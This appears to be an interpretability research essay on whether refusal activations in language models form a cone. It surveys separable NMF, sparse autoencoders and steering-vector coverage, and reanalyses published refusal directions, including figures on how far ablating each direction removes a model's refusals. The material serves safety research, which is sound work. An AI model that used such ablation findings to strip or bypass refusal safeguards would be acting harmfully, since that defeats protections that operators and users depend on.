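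Translation also removes what the rays have in common, which is often what makes them nearly parallel. A further variant subtracts the average activation and then appends the same constant to every activation as an extra coordinate. For the five equally spaced rays, elementary algebra shows that the transformed rays are perpendicular for any $c$ if the average activation equals the average of the rays and the constant is $\sqrt{(1-c)/5}$. At a cosine of 0.9, this raises the theorem's noise limit from 0.0021 to 0.098 per cent. Centring alone would destroy the extreme rays, but this variant centres the activations after rescaling them, and the extra coordinate keeps all the points on one side of a hyperplane. In practice the experimenter has to guess the constant, and no theorem guarantees a good guess.

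*Preconditioning* stretches the space so that the rays become closer to perpendicular. The version in *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2013) finds the smallest ellipsoid that is centred at the origin and contains all the points, then stretches the space to turn the ellipsoid into a ball. Without noise, the rays become exactly perpendicular. The first proof required as many coordinates as rays, and Mizutani extended it to data with more coordinates, such as activations. The stretching can amplify the noise, so the method doesn't eliminate the effect of poor conditioning. An alternative that takes less computation runs successive projection twice and uses the points from the first run to choose the stretch for the second.

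Minimum-volume factorisation, which looks for the smallest simplex around the data, had no guarantee for noisy data until Barbarino and colleagues proved one in 2025. Leaving out constants, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Method | What the data must contain | Noise allowed | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive projection | anchors | $\sigma_{\min}/(\sqrt k\,\rho^2)$ | $\rho^2\varepsilon$ |
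| Successive projection, two rays | anchors | $\sigma_{\min}/\rho$ | $\rho\varepsilon$ |
| Translated version, three rays | anchors | $\sigma_{\min}/\rho$ | $\rho\varepsilon$ |
| Successive projection run twice | anchors | $\sigma_{\min}/(\sqrt k\,\rho^2)$ | $\rho\varepsilon$ |
| Ellipsoid preconditioning | anchors | $\sigma_{\min}$ | $\kappa\varepsilon$ |
| Minimum volume | anchors | $\sigma_{\min}/(k\sqrt k)$ | $\kappa k\sqrt k\,\varepsilon$ |
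| Minimum volume | well-scattered mixtures | $\sigma_{\min}/k^{9/2}$, times a factor that can fall to zero | proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ |

Ellipsoid preconditioning tolerates the most noise if every ray has an anchor and the rays are linearly independent. The table gives the improved limit that Barbarino and colleagues cite; the original proof allowed only $\sigma_{\min}/(k\sqrt k)$. No method can raise the improved limit by more than a constant factor, because noise of length $\sigma_{\min}$ can make the rays linearly dependent.

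Preconditioning also improves recovery in experiments. Barbarino and Gillis placed a point halfway between each pair of ten rays and pushed these midpoints outwards. Successive projection found every anchor up to a noise level of 18.2 per cent. Running it twice raised the limit to 38.0 per cent, and adding the translation and the extra coordinate raised it to 41.7 per cent. They left out the ellipsoid version because it performs much like running the algorithm twice.

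If anchors exist, minimum-volume factorisation has a higher noise limit than plain successive projection only when $\rho^2$ exceeds $k$. For five equally spaced unit rays, that means a cosine above 0.8, ignoring the constants. Its real advantage is that it can work without anchors, but noisy data then have to satisfy a stronger condition than sufficient scattering:

$$\Big\{x \ge 0 : \sum_{i=1}^k x_i \ge p\,\lVert x\rVert\Big\} \subseteq \mathrm{cone}(H), \qquad 1 \le p < \sqrt{k-1}.$$

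At $p=1$ this condition is separability, and as $p$ approaches $\sqrt{k-1}$ it weakens to the original condition. The six prompts that mixed two of three components in a ratio of 80 to 20 satisfy it with $p \approx 1.23$, where the range for three components is 1 to 1.41. The noise limit falls to zero as $p$ approaches $\sqrt{k-1}$, so data that only just satisfy the original condition may be useless once they contain any noise. The guaranteed error also scales with the square root of the noise, so reducing the noise by a factor of 100 improves the guarantee only by a factor of 10.

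### A cone that exists but can't be recovered

Nobody appears to have measured $\sigma_{\min}$ or $\varepsilon$ for refusal activations, but published cosines allow a rough estimate of the conditioning. Five equally spaced rays with pairwise cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, like Joad and colleagues' refusal directions, would have a moderate $\kappa^2$ of between 4 and 9. If the rays for five kinds of harm were as close together as Shah and colleagues' probe vectors, with cosines of about 0.95, $\kappa^2$ would be 96. Probe vectors can be closer together than the activations they detect, so 96 may be too high.

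Raw activations are likely to be worse because they share a common component that makes the rays more nearly parallel. For example, if five perpendicular unit vectors are each added to a common vector of length three that is perpendicular to all of them, any two of the resulting rays have a cosine of 0.9. Subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts, or using one of the translated methods, should remove much of the shared component.

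The number of coordinates also matters, because the theorem limits the total length of the noise. If the noise in each of 4,096 coordinates is independent, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the ray length, its total length is about 64 per cent of the ray length. Projecting the activations onto the five dimensions that contain the rays would reduce it to about 2.2 per cent. That is still seven times the theorem's limit for perpendicular rays, but well below the level at which successive projection failed in the tests with random noise.

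No algorithm can separate two rays once the noise is large enough relative to the distance between them. Unit vectors along two rays with a cosine of 0.9 are about 0.45 apart, so noise of length 0.23 can move both to the same point. If a model had a separate component for each of two kinds of request, an experimenter would find only one in such data. Failing to find several rays is therefore weak evidence that refusal has a single direction, unless the experimenter also shows that the noise was low enough for the search to find them if they existed.

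### Averaging lowers noise and narrows the cone

Averaging several prompts from the same category can reduce noise. Pan and colleagues, in their work on smooth separable NMF, note that averaging $s$ points divides the noise by $\sqrt s$ if the noise is independent from point to point. But if all the hateful prompts in a data set end in the same punctuation mark, the average retains that mark's effect.

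Averaging also mixes the rays unless every prompt is pure. Suppose a category has 100 prompts, and the share of the other components rises evenly from zero in the purest to 40 per cent in the least pure. Averaging the purest $s$ prompts gives an estimate in which the other components make up a share of about $s/500$. Let the five rays have pairwise cosines of 0.5, let each prompt's noise have length 0.5, and let the impurities spread evenly over the other four rays, whose average is 0.79 from the ray being estimated. The typical error is then

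$$\sqrt{\Big(0.79\,\frac{s}{500}\Big)^2 + \frac{0.5^2}{s}} .$$

| Prompts averaged | Noise left | Inward pull | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 37 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Averaging 37 prompts works best here, and averaging all 100 is slightly worse than averaging ten. In a real experiment, however, the experimenter doesn't know which prompts are purest. They could select the prompts with the most extreme activations instead, but this favours prompts whose noise happens to point outwards.

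Difference-in-means directions for separate categories are averages of this kind, so they can make a cone look narrower than it is. If 40 per cent of each category's average came equally from the other four rays, five perpendicular rays would appear to have pairwise cosines of 0.375 instead of 0, and to be half as far apart as they are. This mixing could explain some of the similarity between Joad and colleagues' refusal directions.

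### One odd activation can become a ray

Successive projection selects extreme points, so a single unusual activation can displace a true ray. In the earlier example, the anchors were $(4,0,0)$, $(0,3,0)$ and $(1,1,2)$. If we add an outlier at $(0,0,5)$, the algorithm selects it first because it is the longest vector, then selects $(4,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$, and stops without finding $(1,1,2)$. Testing every point wouldn't find $(1,1,2)$ either, because it is now a mixture of the outlier and the other two anchors.

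Gillis and Vavasis suggest a remedy for outliers that are linearly independent of the true rays. The experimenter selects a few more points than there are rays, fits the coefficients, and discards the points that contribute least to rebuilding the whole data set. Suppose the outlier is instead at $(0,0,0,5)$, in a fourth dimension where every other point is zero. After four selections, the anchors' coefficients sum to 1.83, 1.83 and 1.33 over the whole data set, while the outlier's sum to 1 because it rebuilds only itself. The experimenter then drops the outlier, but has to know in advance how many outliers to expect.

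Smoothed methods require several data points near each ray. *Smoothed Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Nadisic, Gillis and Kervazo, 2021) builds on an algorithm that picks a random direction, finds the $s$ points that extend furthest along it, and averages them. This gives the same result as searching every average of $s$ points, without computing them all. The paper also introduces a smoothed version of successive projection. The experimenter has to choose $s$, and too large a value pulls the estimates inward again.

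Pan and colleagues' convex model estimates the number of points near each ray from the data. Like the single linear program, it reconstructs the data from combinations of the data points themselves, but it minimises the sum of the squared diagonal entries of the weight matrix. Ten identical anchors then receive a weight of one tenth each, so the whole group can be identified from the weights. On Jasper Ridge, an image of four materials, the error in the recovered spectra was 6 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for smoothed successive projection and 48 per cent for ordinary successive projection.

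The model's worst-case guarantee is weaker than the linear program's because it has to identify every point near a ray instead of just one. With five rays and ten points near each, the theorem allows only a forty-fifth as much noise. The model's advantage comes from averaging, so it depends on the noise being independent.

Using the median of each coordinate instead of the average protects further against outliers. In a test with ten points on each of five rays and no other noise, the median recovered the rays exactly with up to nine outliers, while the average got steadily worse. But if only one prompt in the data triggers a real reason for refusing, its activation looks just like an outlier, and a method that relies on groups of points will discard it. To find rare reasons for refusal, an experimenter has to collect several prompts for each.

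## Fitting and testing cones on model activations

Researchers already fit cones to activations, often without calling them cones. Several methods for finding features in neural networks reconstruct each activation as a sum of learned directions with non-negative coefficients, so each reconstruction lies in the conic hull of those directions. Because these methods allow only non-negative coefficients, a successful fit doesn't show that the activations form a cone.

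### Factorising neuron activations

Few researchers use ordinary NMF on language models, because it requires non-negative data. Barez and colleagues warn that preprocessing activations to remove negative entries may distort their geometry. Most instead use *semi-non-negative factorisation*, which keeps the coefficients non-negative but lets the directions have entries of either sign. With this method, separability doesn't make the solution unique, because the directions don't have to be data points.

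Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied this method to the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They recorded the activation of every neuron in a layer for many tokens, then factorised these activations into 100 to 400 features. Each feature is a pattern of neurons that tend to fire together, and the layer's output weights map it to a direction in the residual stream. The apex is easier to choose here than in the residual stream because a neuron at zero adds nothing to the layer's output.

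Shafran and colleagues tested the features by having a language model describe each one from the text that activated it most, then write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to the fitting sentences, about the same as for sparse autoencoders. To test steering, the researchers added each feature while the model continued the words "I think that". They tried seven strengths and both signs, generated eight continuations for each combination, and kept the best result. On this measure, the features beat sparse autoencoders in every layer and often matched or beat difference-in-means vectors.

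If a concept is a cone, adding one of its rays should produce the concept and subtracting the ray should not. This experiment tries both signs of each feature and gives full credit even if only the negative works, which discards the evidence needed to test this prediction. Trying both signs is sensible for finding useful features, since some features suppress a concept, but scoring the two signs separately would show how often the prediction holds.

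In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week had some neurons in common and some exclusive to each day. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered 40 of the 42 scores for other days. Refusals also share a core of features, so they could have the same structure.

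The experimenter also chooses the number of features. When Shafran and colleagues factorised the features again into fewer and fewer features, single days merged into groups such as the weekend and then into a general feature for days. Each level is a valid non-negative fit, so the method can't determine whether the days have seven rays, two or one.

### Sparse autoencoders and archetypal dictionaries

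A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation $x$ as

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0,$$

where the $d_i$ are learned directions, the $z_i$ are coefficients, and $b$ is a learned offset. All reconstructions therefore lie in a cone with its apex at $b$. The cone alone is a weak constraint, because there are usually several times as many directions as coordinates, and together they may surround the apex and generate the whole space. The real constraint is sparsity. Only a few coefficients can be above zero at once, which places each reconstruction in one of a great many small cones.

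*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the shape of the region in which a feature is active depends on the type of autoencoder. In a standard autoencoder, each feature is active in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients, each feature is active on a union of pyramid-shaped regions. The standard type suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate, while TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions. Half-spaces or pyramids found in an experiment may therefore be a property of the autoencoder rather than of the model.

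Training the same autoencoder twice can also give different directions. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this in vision models by pairing the directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaging the cosines of the pairs. They proposed to improve stability by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of data points, which keeps all the directions inside the data's convex hull. Their relaxed version allows small departures from the hull. The table gives results for DINOv2, a vision model, with 2,000 directions:

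| Method | Variation explained | Stability between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF (directions are averages of data points) | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The archetypal version matches the accuracy of the TopK autoencoder and is much more stable. In a second test, on images made by combining four objects, it identified the objects with 94 to 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 to 83 per cent for TopK.

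This is the closest that large-scale feature extraction has come to separable NMF, but two details weaken the connection. To save computation, Fel and colleagues replaced the data with the averages of 32,000 clusters, which pulls the extreme points inwards. They also standardised each coordinate, and if that included subtracting the mean, as it usually does, the data's conic hull was a full subspace and the reconstructions would lie in it whatever the directions were. The gain in stability remains, but it comes from restricting the directions to the convex hull.

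In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about ordinary autoencoders. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 directions had a match in every larger autoencoder. They also prove a uniqueness theorem that doesn't need anchors. Suppose every input uses at most $K$ features, and every possible set of $K$ features occurs in sufficiently varied proportions. Then any smaller set of directions that describes the data exactly must use at least $2K$ directions for some input.

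That condition is hard to meet for refusal. If there were ten grounds for refusing and up to three could occur together, the prompts would have to include all 120 sets of three. Separability would require only ten pure prompts, one for each ground, though these may be harder to write.

### Measuring whether one cone contains another

In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) compare sparse autoencoders with *concept bottleneck models*, which learn to predict labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, before predicting what an image contains. Both produce a list of directions and non-negative coefficients, and Rocchi and colleagues call the conic hull of the directions a *concept cone*. They then ask whether the autoencoder's cone contains the directions for the labelled concepts.

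For each labelled direction $v_i$, they find the best non-negative combination of the autoencoder's directions, with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\alpha_i^* = \arg\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\ \Big\lVert v_i - \sum_j \alpha_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_j .$$

The containment score, which the paper calls coverage, is the total squared length of these combinations divided by that of the labelled directions. A score of 1 means the cone contains every labelled direction.

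As a check, they compared trained TopK autoencoders with untrained ones whose directions were random. They also measured how well the autoencoder's coefficients predicted the labelled concepts, where 1 is perfect:

| Vision model and images | Containment, trained | Containment, random | Prediction, trained | Prediction, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
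| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT, birds | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Random directions scored better on containment and worse on prediction every time. Rocchi and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread of random directions and warn against using containment alone.

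A symmetry argument, which is not in the paper, gives the share of a target's squared length that a cone should capture by chance. If a cone is generated by $N$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, each as likely as its negative, then each direction has an even chance of contributing to the point in the cone nearest the target. When $N$ is no larger than $d$, the cone therefore captures an average share of $N/(2d)$. The share approaches 1 as $N$ approaches $2d$. The autoencoders in the table had twice as many directions as coordinates, so a random cone should capture nearly all of the target's squared length. The penalty on coefficients probably explains why the measured scores were lower.

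The low scores of the trained autoencoders don't show that their directions are wrong, either. The labelled directions are probe vectors, which detect a concept, while an autoencoder's directions are added together to reconstruct an activation. The two can differ even in a perfect cone. In the wedge between $u = (1,0)$ and $v = (1,1)$, the amount of $v$ in any point is its second coordinate, so the ideal probe for $v$ is $(0,1)$, which is outside the wedge. A fairer test would check whether the cone contains new activations, rather than whether it contains probe vectors.

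### Curved sets

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts are smooth curved shapes, called *manifolds*, rather than directions or cones. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found manifolds for colours, temperatures and ages, as well as the familiar circle for days of the week. The curvature also affects the model's behaviour. When they moved an activation step by step from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output changed smoothly.

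In their account, an activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. If every manifold is a ray, the sum is a non-negative combination of directions, so a cone is a special case.

Sparse autoencoders can rebuild a curved set, but only in pieces. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types and found that rebuilding a manifold took many more features than it had dimensions, with single features covering short stretches of it. On the manifold for calendar years, some features were active once every ten years and others marked the decade. Many such divisions fit a curve equally well, which may be why different training runs give different directions. This would not easily explain the 70 per cent of features that Peng and colleagues found in every larger autoencoder, although the two studies used different models.

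The days of the week show how easily a curve can be mistaken for a cone. Seven points on a circle are also the corners of a seven-sided polygon, so a cone with seven rays fits them exactly. This is consistent with GPT-2 having a separate feature for each day. But a cone also includes mixtures, such as a point halfway between Monday and Thursday, which would lie well inside the circle. If no text produces activations there, the cone describes little more than the outline of the data.

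Adding rays to the fit can also distinguish a round cone from a polyhedral one. If the cross-section of the data is a circle, six evenly spaced rays leave some points outside the fitted cone by up to 13 per cent of the radius, and twelve rays leave some outside by up to 3 per cent. More rays keep improving the fit but never make it complete. If the cone is polyhedral, the fit stops improving once the experimenter has found all its rays.

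### No published test on refusal, honesty or harmfulness

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply separable NMF, or any other method of conic hull recovery, to activations for refusal, honesty or harmfulness. The closest studies fit other shapes, so their results cannot support a cone over a subspace. Winninger fits a subspace to refusal. *Minionese* models harmfulness in each language as a subspace, keeping enough singular vectors to account for 95 per cent of the total, and models refusal as a threshold on one direction.

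For honesty, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that training models on wrong answers made their activations almost perfectly separable from those of honest models. This happened within the first few layers in four of five architectures. Linear separability is unrelated to the similarly named condition that the data contain anchors.

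Joad and colleagues came closest to testing for a cone, because the sparse autoencoders they used on refusals have non-negative coefficients. They identified features associated with refusal by comparing how often each feature was active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on benign prompts that it answered. They did not test whether refusal activations fill the cone that those features generate.

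### A test for a cone of activations

The test below is new, and nobody has run it. It combines the recovery methods with controls for the errors described above. It is written for refusal, but the same steps apply to honesty and harmfulness.

The prompts should cover many grounds for refusal, with an equal number of prompts for each. Some prompts should have only one apparent ground and others two. Each prompt needs several paraphrases, because the differences between their activations can be used to estimate the noise.

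The experimenter puts the cone's apex at zero by using the differences in activation between refused prompts and closely matched accepted ones. Repeating the analysis with the average harmless activation as the apex will show how much the results depend on this choice. The experimenter should drop differences that are no larger than the noise, since they could point in any direction. A linear program can then check whether the remaining differences have a pointed conic hull.

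The experimenter next reduces the number of dimensions, because in the full space nearly every activation is an extreme ray. The experimenter randomly assigns half the prompts to a training set, keeping all the paraphrases of a prompt together. An uncentred singular value decomposition of the training half gives the directions to keep. Two to ten dimensions is a reasonable range to try.

The conical hull algorithm then recovers $k$ rays from the training half, for $k = 2, 3$ and so on. Averaging each selected activation with a few close neighbours limits the influence of any single unusual prompt.

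The other half of the prompts shows whether the cone contains new data. Let $E_k$ be the sum of the squared distances from the held-out activations to the cone with $k$ rays, and let $E_1$ be the same sum for the best single ray. The containment score is

$$C_k = 1 - \frac{E_k}{E_1}.$$

A large offset lets even a single ray account for nearly all of the activations' squared length, so dividing by $E_1$ prevents the offset from inflating the score. If $E_1$ is as small as the noise estimate, there is no sign of a second ray.

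The experimenter repeats the whole procedure on, say, 100 random splits and checks whether it finds the same rays each time. Cosines are a poor measure of this when the cone is narrow, because any two activations then have a cosine close to 1. A better measure is the distance between matched rays on a flat cross-section of the cone, relative to the spread of the data on that cross-section.

The experimenter then compares the results with those from data that have no rays. The main null model is a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the experimenter runs the whole procedure on many such clouds. Suppose the cross-section is a round cloud of 500 points, with the furthest about 3.5 standard deviations from the centre. A triangle with its corners at that distance contains about 88 per cent of the cloud, so three rays would appear to fit fairly well even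 though the cloud has none. The real data support a cone only if $k$ rays contain them clearly better than they contain the Gaussian clouds.

A cone could fit better than the Gaussian model even if each kind of refusal formed a separate, tight cluster with nothing in between, because rays through the clusters would fit almost perfectly. To test for this, a second null model draws activations from one Gaussian per kind of refusal. The prompts with two grounds for refusal provide the evidence against this model. If the activations form a cone, the activation for a request that is both hateful and dangerous should be a mixture of the hateful and dangerous rays, with a clearly positive coefficient for each.

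A negative result also needs a control. The experimenter can generate activations from a cone with known rays, add as much noise as was measured in the real data, and run the same procedure on them. If the procedure misses the known rays, its failure to find rays in the real data is little evidence that none exist.

### Intervening on the recovered rays

These steps can show only that the activations form a cone. To test whether the cone's rays control refusal, the experimenter adds each ray to the activations of harmless prompts and ablates it on prompts the model refuses, recording each kind of refusal separately. Rays recovered from the Gaussian clouds serve as controls. If all kinds of refusal share a component, ablating any ray may weaken all of them, so the experimenter checks whether each ray affects its own kind of refusal more than the others.

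Combinations with a negative coefficient test whether the edges of the cone matter. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be unit vectors along two of the cone's rays that raise the log-odds of refusal equally when added. If refusal depends on a single linear readout, effects add up regardless of sign, so $-w_1 + 2w_2$ should work as well as $\tfrac12(w_1 + w_2)$, which lies inside the cone. If only steering vectors inside the cone work, $-w_1 + 2w_2$ should fail because it lies outside.

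The comparison is fair only if both vectors disturb the model equally. When the cosine between the rays is 0.5, the vector outside the cone is twice as long as the one inside. The experimenter can make the lengths equal by adding to the shorter vector a random component perpendicular to all the recovered rays.

The table lists what each account predicts. The predictions for interventions are based on the assumption that the steering vectors that work form the same shape as the activations. If $-w_1 + 2w_2$ induces refusal even though the data otherwise match the cone column, the activations form a cone, but refusal probably doesn't depend on its edges.

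| Step | One ray | Subspace | Cone with $k$ rays | Curved set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that all data lie on one side of the apex | passes | fails | passes | depends on where the curve lies |
| Count dimensions above the noise | one | the dimension of the subspace | at most $k$ | often more than the curve's own dimension |
| Recover rays from half the data | one | no extreme rays | $k$ | more rays as data are added |
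| Measure containment of the other half | one ray is enough | good only if the rays surround the apex | improves until $k$ rays | keeps improving gradually |
| Repeat on new splits | same ray | different rays | same $k$ rays | different points on the same curve |
| Compare with Gaussian clouds | no better | no better | better with $k$ rays | may be better, but the interior is empty |
| Add prompts with two grounds | further along the ray | anywhere in the subspace | between the two rays | on the curve |
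| Ablate each ray | removes all refusal | removes refusal only in part | mainly removes its own kind | mainly affects nearby prompts |
| Add $-w_1$ to harmless prompts | no refusal | refusal | no refusal | depends on the curve |
| Add $-w_1 + 2w_2$ to harmless prompts | no second ray to test | refusal | no refusal | usually leaves the curve and fails |

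## How much of a behaviour one steering vector reaches

Most steering experiments use a single vector, even when researchers suspect that a behaviour has several components. Suppose that refusal activations do form a cone, with extreme rays along the unit vectors $w_1, \dots, w_r$. The *coverage* of a unit steering vector $v$ is the share of these rays with which it has at least a required cosine $\tau$:

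$$\mathrm{cov}_\tau(v) = \frac{1}{r}\,\#\{\,i : v^{\top}w_i \ge \tau\,\}.$$

The required cosine $\tau$ depends on the model. If an activation has to move a distance $s$ along a ray before the model refuses, and the model writes coherent text only while the added vector is shorter than $L$, then $\tau = s/L$. Published work on steering doesn't use this measure, but its main properties follow from elementary geometry.

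### The best single vector for a cone

Take $r$ unit rays in which every pair has the same cosine $c$, and let $\bar w$ be their average. A vector's lowest cosine with the rays can't exceed its average cosine with them, so

$$\min_i v^{\top}w_i \;\le\; v^{\top}\bar w \;\le\; \lVert\bar w\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{r + r(r-1)c}{r^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(r-1)c}{r}} .$$

The unit vector along $\bar w$ reaches this limit because it has the same cosine with every ray. For five rays, this central vector gives the following results:

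| Cosine between rays | Lowest cosine of the best vector | Strength needed, relative to steering along the ray itself | Share of a ray's squared length that ablation removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.447 | 2.24 times | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.775 | 1.29 times | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.959 | 1.04 times | 92% |

Adding rays makes little difference unless they are close to perpendicular. As the number of rays $r$ grows, the lowest cosine between the single vector and any ray falls towards $\sqrt c$. When $c = 0.5$, one vector can therefore have a cosine of at least 0.707 with every ray, however many there are.

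If the central vector falls short of $\tau$, another vector can still cover $m$ of the rays whenever $\tau \le \sqrt{(1+(m-1)c)/m}$. For example, if the longest usable vector is 1.5 times as long as the required shift, $\tau$ is 0.67. One vector then covers all five rays when $c = 0.5$, but only two when the rays are perpendicular.

A single vector works less well for ablation, which has no adjustable strength. After the central vector is ablated from $r$ rays, the remainders of any two have a cosine of $-1/(r-1)$, or $-0.25$ for five rays. The remainders add up to zero, so no other vector can have a positive cosine with all of them. Ablating the central vector removes only what the rays have in common, and removing the rest takes $r-1$ more vectors.

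Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured a quantity close to coverage, using individual prompts instead of rays. Braun tested Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun averaged 250 activation differences into a steering vector and computed the cosine of each difference with that average. Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions in the sets where these cosines were high. In the six sets where steering worked worst, the differences pointed in scattered directions, and some were perpendicular to the vector. If the differences have equal lengths, the square-root formula also gives their average cosine with the vector, with $c$ as the average cosine between pairs. The result is a correlation in one model, but it suggests that coverage can be estimated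 before steering.

### Eleven refusal directions in one model

Joad and colleagues published the cosines between their 11 refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B, so we can calculate coverage for real directions. Each direction came from 32 prompts of one kind and 32 benign ones. Recomputing a direction with fresh prompts of the same kind gave almost the same result, with cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

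The 11 directions form two groups. Seven concern safety and content policy, and have an average cosine of 0.71 with one another. The other four concern requests that are incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported or humanising, and have an average of 0.64. The average between the groups is 0.42, and the lowest cosine of any pair is $-0.06$. But the vector from the origin to the nearest point in the directions' convex hull has a cosine of at least 0.66 with all 11. The true figure for refusal may be lower, because ten of the 11 directions share the same pool of benign prompts, and anything unusual about that pool shifts them all the same way.

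Joad and colleagues tested the directions as steering vectors by adding each one to activations on 200 prompts. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. The table compares coverage, calculated from the published cosines, with the vectors' effects in Gemma. The last column gives the share of refused prompts, pooled across all kinds, that the model stopped refusing after ablation.

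| Direction | Cosine with the core safety direction | Directions it covers at $\tau = 0.5$, out of 11 | Benign prompts refused at strength 60 | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 4 | 47% | 0.0% |
| Humanising | 0.23 | 4 | 66% | 0.4% |
| Unsupported | 0.30 | 7 | 69% | 3.1% |
| Indeterminate | 0.31 | 9 | 71% | 1.3% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 8 | 100% | 0.0% |
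| Over-refusal | 0.63 | 5 | 96% | 4.0% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 8 | 99% | 1.3% |
| Safety concerns | 0.66 | 11 | 96% | 0.4% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 8 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Crime | 0.73 | 8 | 100% | 14.1% |
| Core safety | 1.00 | 7 | 99% | 1.8% |

Coverage predicts behaviour poorly. The direction for indeterminate requests covers nine of the 11 but produces fewer refusals than the over-refusal direction, which covers five. The direction for safety concerns covers all 11, yet ablating it has almost no effect. The cosine with the core safety direction predicts induced refusal better, and it ranks the four weakest directions correctly. That would make sense if all the directions act through one control that lies closer to the safety group. However, seven of the 11 directions are so near the maximum that their order means little.

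### One control, with differences in style

Joad and colleagues conclude that steering produces nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones, whichever direction is used. The results for Gemma at strength 100 fit this conclusion, since all 11 directions made it refuse at least 92 per cent of the harmful prompts and at least 88 per cent of the benign ones. But refusal rates can't reveal much difference between directions when the model refuses nearly everything.

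Differences between the directions show up when steering is weaker. At strength 30, every direction made Gemma refuse more than 90 per cent of the harmful prompts, but refusals of benign prompts ranged from 38 to 82 per cent. In Llama 3 8B at strength 1, all 11 directions produced refusals on 30 to 34 per cent of benign prompts, but refusals of harmful prompts ranged from 46 to 60 per cent. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests had no effect, even at the strength chosen for the main comparison. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the curves remain distinguishable at moderate strength. "One knob" is a fair description of the general pattern, but the directions aren't interchangeable.

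A shared core, like the one in the earlier example of hateful and dangerous requests, would let distinct directions share a control. Let each direction combine the core $d$ with a part $p_i$ of its own, all perpendicular unit vectors:

$$w_i = a\,d + b\,p_i, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1 .$$

Any two directions then have a cosine of $a^2$. Adding $\alpha w_i$ moves the activation by $\alpha a$ along $d$ for every $i$, and by $\alpha b$ along $p_i$. The average cosine in Gemma is 0.55, which gives $a = 0.74$ and $b = 0.67$. If $d$ determines whether the model refuses and $p_i$ affects only the wording, all the directions will produce equal refusal rates, although 45% of each one's squared length lies along $p_i$.

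The choice of steering direction changed how Gemma worded its refusals. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons that steered models gave for refusing 25 harmful prompts per direction. With either the humanising or the unsupported direction, every refusal in Gemma cited the model's own limitations, such as having no body. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76 per cent treated the request as unclear. The effect was weaker in the other two models, where the humanising direction mostly produced safety refusals.

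Differences in topic don't fully explain this. Joad and colleagues rewrote the safety prompts to keep their topics but call for a refusal based on the model's limitations, then computed a new direction. Steering with it raised the number of such refusals from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting the same prompts as unclear requests did not produce a similar increase (14 before, 11 after), perhaps because an obviously harmful request draws a safety refusal even when it is worded vaguely.

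Their evidence for a shared core inside the model comes from sparse autoencoders. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features (out of 16,384) most strongly associated with refused harmful prompts rather than answered benign ones, and they repeated this in three layers. They report that 878 to 893 features appear in all 11 lists. That can't be right, because the least similar pair of lists in each layer shares only 731 to 787 features, and all 11 lists can't share more features than any two of them do. Two random lists would share only about 61, so the overlap is real, though using the same pool of benign prompts for every list probably inflates it.

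### What ablation leaves behind

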